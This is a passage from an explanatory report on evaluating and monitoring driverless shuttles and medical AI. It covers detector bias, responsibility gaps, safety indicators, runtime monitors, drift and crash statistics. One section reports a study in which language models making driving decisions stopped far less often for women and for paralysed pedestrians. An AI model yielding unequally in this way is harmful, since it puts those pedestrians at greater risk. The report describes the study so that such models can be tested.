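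For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park and trained seven detectors on the recordings. The detector with the best overall score reached 72 out of 100 on people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44 on pedestrians without aids and 9 on cane users. Wheelchair users are therefore not inherently hard to detect, at least in a car park similar to the scenes used in training. The detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, which makes the low score less worrying because a shuttle should brake for both.

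The operator could look for a gap between groups in its own tests, but this is difficult for small groups. If 2% of its 60,000 recorded approaches involve wheelchair users, that is 1,200 approaches. Even if the detector misses none of them, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as about 1 in 400, because zero failures in *n* trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate no higher than 1 in 20,000, the operator would need about 60,000 approaches to wheelchair users without a miss, which would take 41 years to record on the route. A more practical test is to compare the distances at which the detector recognises each group, because a difference in distance shows up after far fewer runs.

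A vehicle that detects everyone equally well may still give way to some people less often, as human drivers do. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a US study which found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross than White ones. The team tested language models, which some researchers now use to make driving decisions. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added details about the person, and asked each model whether to stop.

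In a study using written driving scenes, Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes that did not mention the pedestrian's sex, 61% of those with a woman and 10% of those with a person described as paralysed. It may have inferred that a paralysed person would not step out, though the scenes stated otherwise. Mistral, another small model, stopped slightly more often for women than for men. Differences for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o were mostly insignificant. The study gives reason to test driving models for such bias, but it does not measure how real vehicles behave because no vehicle moved.

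Medical devices raise the same concern. The kidney-failure model mentioned earlier was trained almost entirely on men's records. Preston and colleagues describe a study in which an AI tool classified skin lesions better than clinicians did on images like those in its training data, but performed much worse on other images. The study compared kinds of images rather than groups of patients, but a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data still has good reason to check a tool's performance for each group before relying on its average.

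### Fewer collisions, different victims

The shuttles could be safer than the minibuses they replace but bring a smaller improvement for wheelchair users. In ordinary traffic, wheelchair users in the US were already about 36% more likely than other pedestrians to die in a crash with a vehicle, according to Georgetown University research reported in Safety+Health's *Wheelchair users face greater pedestrian-related risks, study says*. The figure is uncertain because police reports often omit whether the victim used a wheelchair, as CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (2015) notes.

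Assume that the minibuses hit 20 pedestrians per century of service and that wheelchair users, who make up 2% of those crossing, face a 36% higher risk. Assume also that the shuttles hit only ten, in line with the operator's limit, but are ten times as likely to hit a wheelchair user as anyone else. The expected numbers are then:

| Collisions per century | Minibuses | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 0.5 | 1.7 |
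| Everyone else | 19.5 | 8.3 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

The best argument for launching the service is that ten fewer people would be hurt, and each of them matters as much as any wheelchair user. The city would also be responsible for the injuries it allowed by keeping the minibuses. Nobody chose the present distribution of risk for its fairness, so nobody has a special claim to keep it.

Opponents can reply that a lower risk for other pedestrians does not benefit a wheelchair user whose own risk has tripled. She can also object that the operator knew about the flaw and launched anyway, whereas a driver who fails to see her makes an unplanned mistake. She could reasonably reject the service under the York definition, at least if the operator could have repaired the detector first. The UN draft's comparison with a competent and careful human driver supports the same conclusion, because such drivers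 do not overlook wheelchair users ten times as often as they overlook other people.

The decision depends heavily on the alternatives. If a repair takes a year, keeping the minibuses until then adds 0.1 expected collisions in total, while launching now adds about 0.01 for wheelchair users. Someone who cares only about the total will launch now, but someone who gives priority to the people made worse off may still wait. Both might accept another option, such as launching now with an attendant at the crossings that wheelchair users use most. If no such option exists and the repair proves impossible, better data will not resolve the disagreement, because it is about values.

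### Who answers for harm

Suppose a driverless shuttle stops at roadworks and asks a remote assistant for help. She sees an empty lane on her screen and tells the shuttle to proceed, and it hits a cyclist. Her video was half a second late, and the shuttle's detector also missed him. The developer trained the detector but couldn't have predicted this miss. The operator chose to run the service but can't tell from the detector's weights whom it will overlook. The assistant gave the command, but based it on delayed video. People usually blame someone who knew what was happening and could have prevented it, and nobody fully meets that condition. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

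The gap is also a safety problem before any accident happens. Preston and colleagues note that when responsibility is unclear, poor oversight can let hazards go unnoticed. In this case, the developer may assume that the operator checks the video delay, while the operator assumes that the developer has already checked it.

One remedy is to give the human real control. Porter and colleagues say that effective intervention needs enough time, knowledge and skill, and accessible controls. The assistant doesn't have enough time. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 12.5 metres during the half-second video delay and the one second she takes to react, and normal braking takes another 11.6 metres, so she can't stop it in time for anyone who appears less than 24 metres ahead. If the company blames her anyway, she becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for something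 she could barely control. Porter and colleagues suggest that a vehicle should come to a safe stop before it hands over control. That helps during the handover, but the assistant would still depend on the video when she told the shuttle to move off.

Another remedy is to make the operator pay for every injury, whoever was at fault, and require it to carry insurance. The cyclist would then receive compensation without having to prove how the detector failed. But this wouldn't establish who should have acted differently, and an operator might find the premiums cheaper than fixing the detector.

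The companies could also allocate duties in advance. The developer would have to report known weaknesses, and the operator would have to suspend the service when the video delay exceeds a limit. Logs would record whether each did so, making failures easier to trace. However, the strongest company usually drafts the contract, and it may assign the assistant duties she can't perform.

Some people deny that there is a responsibility gap. The executives who approved the service accepted a residual risk of one collision every ten years, so they knew that a shuttle would probably hit someone eventually. They can answer for that decision even though nobody could foresee the particular collision. This argument is persuasive about who owes the cyclist an explanation, but less persuasive about who is to blame if the executives took every reasonable precaution. Porter and colleagues leave responsibility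 out of their argument and envisage a separate, connected argument to address it. An operator who completed only the first argument might not have named anyone to answer for a death.

### Choices that evidence leaves open

Suppose the developer offers two versions of the detector. Version A seriously misses 1 in 20,000 people on foot and 1 in 5,000 wheelchair users. Version B seriously misses 1 in 8,000 of both. In 73,000 encounters a year, 2% of them with wheelchair users, A would produce about four serious misses and B about nine. B is safer for wheelchair users but less safe for people on foot. More testing would make these figures more precise, but it would not settle whether equal miss rates are worth five extra serious misses a year.

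An engineer can calculate the figures but has no authority to choose between the two groups. A city council or a regulator has that authority because it answers to both. The safety case should record who decided, what figures they saw, what they chose and why, who objected, and when the decision will be reviewed. For the shuttles, the entry might read: "On 14 March the city's transport committee chose version A by six votes to three, because it expects fewer people to be hurt. The wheelchair users' association objected that its members would bear the remaining risk. Shuttles will slow to 15 km/h at the clinic crossing until the developer closes the gap. The committee will review the decision on 14 September."

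Porter and colleagues warn that wealthy and vocal parties can dominate this kind of deliberation. A published entry makes that easier to detect, because readers can compare the objections with the reasons for overruling them. The entry is less useful if the operator chose which objectors to invite.

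## How indicators and monitors watch a system in operation

When the transport committee reviews its choice of detector in September, it will need evidence from the service in operation, because the tests ended before the service opened. To gather it, engineers calculate indicators from the whole fleet's records over weeks or months and look for signs that a claim in the safety case is false. They also fit each vehicle with runtime monitors, components that check the system while it operates and make it slow down or stop when it crosses a limit.

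### Figures that can prove a claim wrong

UL 4600 requires a safety case to include safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold is evidence against the claim.

Many figures that operators publish have no such claim behind them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that Waymo, the US driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026 and that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Investors need both figures, but neither, however high or low, would show that the cars are unsafe. Reliability figures can even mislead. If the shuttle operator stopped its vehicles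 from braking for unclear shapes, they would keep better time but could be less safe.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and late detections. UL 4600 does not let operators rely on lagging indicators alone, because they can miss a rise in risk. The shuttles' safety case, for example, predicts 0.07 collisions with pedestrians a year, so 93% of years should pass without one. If the risk became five times as high, 70% of years would still pass without one. A first year without a collision is therefore little evidence that the risk has stayed low.

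A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. UL 4600 recommends comparing an indicator's predictions with what later happens and adjusting the indicator accordingly. For example, if late detections halve but emergency braking stays as frequent, late detections may be the wrong thing to measure.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, because an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. They write that a breach means the claim is violated. That holds for a quantity engineers can measure exactly, such as the thickness of a brake pad, but it is too strong for a count of rare events, which can cross a threshold by chance. They also propose indicators that check whether the other indicators are adequate, and call the work initial. If a shuttle hit someone and no lower-level indicator had given a warning,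 the operator would learn that its indicators were inadequate, but only after the collision.

### An indicator for the shuttles

With the radar brake fitted, the shuttles' safety case relies on the detector seriously missing no more than 1 in 20,000 pedestrians. An indicator for that claim could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector seriously misses no more than 1 in 20,000 pedestrians who are in view from at least 25 metres |
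| Measured quantity | The distance at which the detector first recognises each pedestrian. Closer than 21 metres, the full stopping distance, is a serious miss; 21 to 25 metres is a late detection |
| Data source | Each shuttle's log, marked with the software version |
| Independent check | Radar brake records and fixed street cameras |
| Expected at most | 0.3 serious misses and 10 late detections a month |
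| Alarm rule | Two serious misses or 17 late detections in a calendar month |
| Response | Find the cause within two days; until then, run the affected shuttles at 20 km/h or withdraw them |

People who step out from behind a van do not count here, because the safety case covers them with a separate claim that the shuttle slows beside parked vehicles. The software version matters because a mid-month update would otherwise mix records from two detectors.

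The log has no entry for a pedestrian the detector never recognises, which is a serious gap. If the detector first recognises a woman at 8 metres, the software can trace her back through earlier images and show that she was already in view at 25 metres. An indicator based only on the log would therefore look better when the detector missed people entirely than when it recognised them late. The operator needs sources that do not depend on the detector, such as the radar and cameras fixed to lamp posts at two crossings. Reviewers count the pedestrians in the street recordings without seeing the shuttles' log, because knowing what the detector found would influence what they notice.

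### One month's figures

Suppose the shuttles approach 6,000 pedestrians in October. The log shows 18 late detections and no serious misses. The radar brake also fired four times when the log recorded no one ahead. Reviewers watch those recordings and find two cardboard boxes, a bin, and a woman in a dark coat pushing a bicycle. The detector never recognised the woman, so there was at least one serious miss.

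Reviewers count 1,500 approaches at the street cameras, and all the pedestrians appear in the log. By the 3/*n* rule, this result rules out only miss rates above 1 in 500. A sample of this size would reveal a gross failure, such as a software fault that deletes entries, but it is far too small to confirm a miss rate of 1 in 20,000.

One serious miss is weak evidence against the claim, because a detector that performs as claimed will have at least one in 26% of months. The rule therefore triggers only when there are at least two in the same month, which would happen by chance about once in 27 months. If an update pushed the rate back to 1 in 2,000, its level before the operator retrained the detector, the rule would trigger in the first month 80% of the time. If the rate rose only to three times the claimed level, the rule would take more than four months on average to trigger.

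Late detections are more frequent, so they reveal a smaller change sooner. The operator still has to choose a threshold:

| Alarm at | False alarm, if the rate is normal | Average wait, if the rate rises by half | Average wait, if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 a month | every 7 months | 1.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 17 a month | every 3 years | 3 months | 1.3 months |
| 20 a month | every 24 years | 8 months | 1.9 months |

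A low threshold produces more false alarms, which take up staff time and eventually make staff less attentive, but a high one leaves pedestrians exposed for longer. The right choice depends on how much harm each month of delay could cause, so an operator with a thousand shuttles should accept more false alarms than an operator with ten. The larger operator could also count events weekly, since its fleet produces enough of them.

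October's 18 late detections cross the threshold of 17. Half of them come from one shuttle, which should have had about one. A mechanic had replaced its camera and left it pointing slightly too low. The other nine shuttles had nine late detections in total, the expected number, so the operator withdraws one vehicle and runs the rest as normal. If the detections had been spread evenly, it would have slowed the whole fleet to 20 km/h, because at that speed a shuttle needs to recognise a pedestrian from about 11 metres instead of 21.

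Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of responses, from lowering the speed to closing off streets and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They warn that the response may still come too late. Much depends on whether the operator chooses the response in advance and names the person who can order it, because a manager with a timetable to keep has a reason to treat 18 as bad luck.

### Monitors on the vehicle

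An indicator can take months to reveal a problem, but a runtime monitor has to act within a fraction of a second. The simplest kind enforces a physical envelope, a set of limits calculated from the mechanics of the vehicle. The shuttle's radar brake, for example, could fire when the nearest obstacle is closer than the emergency stopping distance. At a speed of *v* metres per second, that distance is 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres, or 11 metres at 30 km/h. Normal braking should begin at 16 metres, so the monitor acts only when the main system has already failed to brake.

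A second kind checks that the vehicle is still within its operational design domain. This is easy for some limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Tesla extended its robotaxis' hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said they could not yet run later because they might run over pets that are hard to see at night. A clock can enforce that limit. A light meter can enforce the shuttles' limit to daylight and dusk, but it has to allow time for a shuttle to finish its trip. If the light will fall below the limit at 17:42 and the longest trip takes 15 minutes, the last shuttle must leave by 17:27.

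Other boundaries are harder to monitor because no simple sensor measures them. In May 2026, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operate around construction sites, although federal crash records contained no Phoenix incident connected with freeway construction. A leading indicator ought to work this way, prompting the company to narrow the domain before anyone is hurt. To enforce the limit by itself, a car would have to recognise cones, barriers and temporary signs, which again requires learned perception. Withdrawing from freeways altogether avoids this problem because the car needs only a map to stay off them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company did so again in November, pausing freeway driving across the US after a ban in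 California.

The third kind checks for input unlike the data the network was trained on, a task called out-of-distribution detection. One method records the network's internal values for the training images and measures how far a new image's values are from them. Another trains several networks and checks whether their outputs differ. The main network's confidence score is a poor guide because it can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training data.

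Researchers often set the threshold of such a detector so that it flags 95% of unfamiliar images, then report how many familiar images it flags by mistake. At that threshold, the detector misses 1 unfamiliar image in 20 even in testing. These detectors generally do well when new images look nothing like the familiar ones and worse when the difference is subtle. Subtle differences, such as a coat that blends into a hedge, matter most for the shuttles.

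False alarms cause as much trouble. Suppose 1 approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of ordinary approaches. In a month of 6,000 approaches, it would flag about six unfamiliar ones and 300 ordinary ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false. If engineers raised the threshold until it flagged only six ordinary approaches a month, it might catch fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones. They cannot reduce both false alarms and missed detections without a better detector or a second source of information.

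### When stopping is the hazard

Most monitors ultimately respond by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, a state the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Stopping still carries some risk. If the shuttles stopped abruptly for each of the 300 false alarms, they would make 3,600 such stops a year. If only 1 in 5,000 led a following driver to hit the shuttle, there would be 0.72 collisions a year, ten times the number of pedestrian collisions the safety case predicts. Most would be less severe than hitting a pedestrian, but the monitor would still have created a new hazard, and the operator would do better to let it slow the shuttle down instead.

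Real vehicles give some sign of the problem. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites research that found 58% of the driverless-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated Cruise for hard braking after several such collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after the company issued a software recall. The Los Angeles Times counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, 82 of them while the car was stopped. Some of those cars were presumably waiting at red lights, so the count does not show how many stops were unnecessary. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a clearer case, in which a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes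 when a dog entered the road and another vehicle hit it from behind, though a human driver might have braked too.

A false alarm can also lead to harm when the fallback is inadequate. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding error for a fault in the vehicle's position. The monitor's false alarm shut down the driving system without stopping the vehicle safely, and the crash followed within 2.5 seconds.

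Stopping is worse when the whole fleet does it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out, and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. Each car may have had a good reason to be cautious, but together they blocked streets that emergency services could have needed, which the safety case for one vehicle would not show. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's transport authority had described unplanned stops in traffic lanes lasting from minutes to hours, many on streets with public transport. It thought reported incidents were only a fraction of the total, since people rarely call the emergency number about a parked car late at night. Activists later showed that anyone could cause such a stop by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet.

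A good fallback therefore has several steps. The shuttle could slow down first, then continue to the next bus stop if its brakes and sensors still work, and stop in the lane only if continuing would be more dangerous. Someone must then be able to move it. Under the rules described in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Moving after a stop can also be dangerous, as when the Cruise car in San Francisco stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian.

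### When the world changes after release

Some changes happen too gradually for an onboard monitor to detect. Engineers track this kind of distribution shift, often called drift, by comparing recent data with the data they tested on. One common measure sorts the data into groups and adds up (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*) across the groups, where *p* is a group's share in the test data and *q* is its share in the recent data. The result is zero if the shares are the same, and as a rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

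In the shuttles' test recordings, 75% of approaches took place in daylight and 8.3% involved people in dark clothing at dusk. If those shares become 50% and 33.3% in winter and the others stay the same, the measure is 0.45, so the operator learns of the shift without anyone checking whether the detector was right. But the measure doesn't reflect how dangerous a shift is. If the extra people at dusk wore light clothing instead, it would be 0.37, still a large shift, although the detector missed nobody in that group during the tests. Weighting each group by its miss rate, as in the earlier winter estimate, corrects for this, but only for groups the operator listed, so the reviewers' street recordings are still necessary.

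Medical devices drift for similar reasons. Suppose a hospital uses software that marks possible bleeding on head scans so that doctors read the urgent ones first. It catches 95% of bleeds until the hospital buys a new scanner whose images have a different texture, and then it catches 85%. The hospital sees 40 bleeds a month, so the software's average misses rise from two a month to six. An alarm set at five or more misses a month would go off by chance about once in 20 months before the change, and in about three months out of four after it.

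The hospital can count the software's misses quickly because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. For software that predicts cancer, it may take years to learn whether a prediction was right. The radiologist's reading is not fully independent of the software, because a tired doctor who sees no mark on a scan may look less carefully and miss the same bleed. The count would then be too low, as with the shuttle's log. Some hospitals could have a second doctor read a random sample of scans without the software's marks.

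The manufacturer can then retrain the software on images from the new scanner, but in the US a significant change to a medical device may need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To avoid a full application for every update, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. FDA guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application.

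A plan might allow the developers to retrain the head-scan software for new scanner models if the new version catches at least 95% of 300 bleeds in scans they never used, and does no worse than the old version for any age group. With 300 bleeds, the measured rate is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points either way. The plan would not cover using the software on children or to look for tumours.

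The best argument for such plans is that slow approval harms patients by keeping a worse version in use. The drawbacks are that the regulator reviews a promise about future tests instead of the results, and that a manufacturer can plan only for changes it foresees. A plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes to its product. When a hospital changes its scanner, the device may perform worse even though its software is the same, and someone still has to notice the decline. The National Academies committee similarly says that existing rules on updates will have to expand to deal with repeated changes to a model and expected changes in its surroundings.

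California takes a stricter approach to vehicles. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, a company must obtain a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Each modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. This gives the regulator more control, but it could also discourage companies from making changes that would improve safety.

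### California's disengagement counts

For years the best-known public indicator for driverless cars was the disengagement, which in California law meant switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. Consumer Watchdog (2026), a campaign group, published these figures from the state's reports for December 2024 to November 2025:

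| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The group used them to argue that Uber should not launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology. Read literally, the table implies that Amazon's Zoox is three times as good as Waymo and more than 90 times as good as Nuro.

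The mileages are consistent with the state's totals, but they cover only part of the testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives more than 9 million test miles for all companies, and the Assembly paper says that 4.192 million of them were driverless. That leaves at least 4.8 million with a safety driver, which is close to the 4.72 million total for the three companies in the table, so the table probably leaves out driverless testing. The DMV's announcement lists no counts by company, so it does not confirm the 174, 20 and 244. It also warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

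Chance does not explain the gap between Waymo and Zoox. With only 20 events, Zoox's long-run average could plausibly be from 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, but Waymo's would be about 17,000 to 22,000. The gap may well reflect something other than safety, because each company decides what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Suppose two shuttles with safety drivers each cover 10,000 kilometres and hesitate 50 times. One driver takes over at every hesitation, and the other waits until danger is obvious, which happens five times. The first shuttle scores 200 kilometres per disengagement and the second 2,000, though the second driver put people on the street at more risk. If companies compete on this figure, they have a reason to tell their drivers to wait.

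Test conditions matter as much. A company that tests on quiet, familiar streets will have fewer disengagements than one that sends its cars into fog or heavy traffic to find weaknesses. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed, since the cause could be the software, the roads or the instructions to drivers.

The counts also omit most of the driving that affects the public. Companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so the figures exclude Waymo's paid service, which was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. They also exclude simulation, testing in other states and systems below Level 3, which a human must supervise at all times. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to EVXL's *Tesla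 vs. Waymo* (2026), which cites a Reuters investigation. Its lack of reported disengagements is therefore no evidence of how well its cars drive.

The record over time is just as hard to interpret. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported that Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020 and Cruise 28,520. By 2025 Waymo was a third worse by this measure, although it had moved from testing to running a large driverless service. Cruise, which had nearly matched Waymo in 2020, lost its permit less than three years later after the dragging accident.

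Disengagements could still be a useful leading indicator within one company, on one route and with fixed instructions to drivers. An operator could tie them to a claim, such as "a safety driver has to prevent a collision no more than once in 50,000 kilometres", and replay each event in simulation to see what would have happened without the driver. The published counts were not tied to any claim or threshold, so no result could have shown that anything was wrong.

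California abolished the reports in its new regulations of April 2026. Companies must instead report system failures, total mileage and every "immobilization", meaning a driverless vehicle stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives it away. For each immobilization, they must state how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked emergency crews, stood on rail tracks or stopped at the same time as others from the same company. The rules also apply to paid services and cover the hazard that appeared in San Francisco's power cut.

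During testing, companies must also report hard braking, defined as slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed. This is harder to manipulate than a driver's judgment, because anyone with the vehicle's data can apply the definition. But a company could improve its figure by making its cars brake too gently, so the braking reports need to be read alongside the collision reports. The requirement covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). If the ten shuttles ran in California on a street with a 30 km/h limit, the state would receive no reports of their hard braking.

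## What crash and mileage records can prove

Companies, newspapers and regulators quote crash records more than any other lagging indicator for driverless vehicles. But serious crashes are rare, so a record that looks excellent may cover too few miles to prove much.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose every mile a vehicle drives carries the same risk *r* of injuring someone. The chance of driving *n* miles without an injury is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). That chance falls below 5% when *rn* exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So *n* miles without an injury rules out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above 3/*n* per mile. The shuttle operator used the same rule for its detector, counting approaches instead of miles.

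The ten shuttles drive 365,000 km in their first year and injure nobody. This rules out rates above one injury per 122,000 km, but at that rate the shuttles would injure three people a year. According to the safety case, they will have no more than one pedestrian collision in ten years. To demonstrate that from the record alone, they would have to run for 30 years without a collision. Even at the rate predicted in the safety case, 0.07 collisions a year, they would have only a 12% chance of going that long without one. After one collision, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required period rises from 30 years to 47.

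*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by the US research institute RAND, made this arithmetic well known. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have needed 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to a total that seemed out of reach in 2016. Those miles included deaths, so the simple rule does not apply to them.

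### Starting with some confidence

The target for an airliner is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby rule out proof by testing alone. They start from the result that a system that has run *n* hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another *n*. This follows if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test. The chance of another *m* hours without failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is only 9% when *m* is ten times as large as *n*.

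Engineers who are already 95% confident in the design can expect the tenfold return on testing that the discussion of safety cases mentioned, and a short calculation shows why. In the other 5% of cases, the system has a dangerous fault with an unknown failure rate. Let *x* be the chance that such a faulty system would pass *n* hours of testing. A system that has passed then survives another 10*n* hours with probability

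(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the engineers assume the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction, which is why the method is called conservative Bayesian inference. That value is about 0.78, which represents a fault mild enough to go undetected in the test but serious enough to cause failures later. The formula then gives 96%, compared with 9% for engineers who knew nothing beforehand.

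Most of that 96% comes from the design work, not the test. The same test would raise engineers' confidence from 50% to only 60%. The shuttle operator can't claim any confidence that its detector is faultless, because it already knows the detector has faults, and its own safety case allows one serious miss in 20,000 approaches. It might make that claim for the radar brake, which contains no learned component.

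Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "bootstrapping" for letting each clean period of service justify a longer one. Going from 10,000 test hours to a billion hours of service takes five tenfold steps, but the public bears the risk in every step after the test. A shuttle operator can expand in stages the same way, even without the 95%, by starting with two shuttles at low speed and adding more only as the clean record grows.

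They wrongly convert a target for cars of one death per billion miles, at 25 mph, into 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A billion miles at 25 mph takes 40 million hours, so the correct figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. They expect the public to demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, who have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and they say this would match or exceed the standard for airliners. With the correct conversion, those targets are about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, on either side of the airliner standard of 10⁻⁹. The correction helps their argument, because with the printed conversion neither target would reach that standard.

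### What US companies have to report

Most public data on driverless crashes come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, the companies must report only the more serious crashes. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

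That amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and changed what the numbers mean:

| | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | Damage of any amount | Damage above $1,000, or less in some cases, such as a crash that involved no other vehicle |
| Several companies connected with one crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless the others know something different |
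| A month without a crash | Report anyway | No report |

The old deadline comes from a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The order was issued in April 2025 and runs for three years, so the main source of national data will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews the order.

The higher reporting threshold excludes many trivial incidents. Under the old rules, one company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. But the change also makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, because a fall in reported crashes may come from the new definition rather than better driving.

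NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and the agency warns that it has not adjusted its counts for either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the order is useful for noticing incidents but unsuited to comparing risk, since a company with more miles or more difficult streets has more chances to crash. Better recording equipment also leads to more reports. Makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them.

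The Los Angeles Times review of October 2026 shows how a raw crash count can mislead. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, but its mileage grew much faster. Waymo drove 5.03 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its total had reached 67.1 million by June 2026, so its cars drove about 62 million miles in the 18 months after 2024. Even if all of this year's crashes had happened by June, the rate would be 6.5 per million miles, against 13.7 in 2024. Crashes per month nearly quadrupled, while the rate per mile fell by at least half.

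The newspaper also reports a fall, but a steeper one, from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The new reporting threshold probably explains some of it. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the incidents they studied from 2021 to 2024 too minor for an ordinary person to report to the police. A rule that excluded most such incidents could greatly reduce the reported rate even if the driving stayed the same.

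### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo is the only large operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Its page gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the underlying counts follow. It draws the 95% intervals as error bars, and the ones below are calculated from the counts:

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Average human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
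|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | about 85–97% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The precision of a crash rate depends on how many crashes the smaller fleet had and would be expected to have, not on its share of the nation's driving. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year (quoted in Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*), but that objection does not hold for injuries.

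The group has a point about deaths. Human-driven vehicles in the study by Teoh and colleagues were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in that period, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. If there were no others, average drivers would do that well about 6% of the time by luck. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

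Most of the remaining doubt concerns the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo calculates this rate from state records of police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

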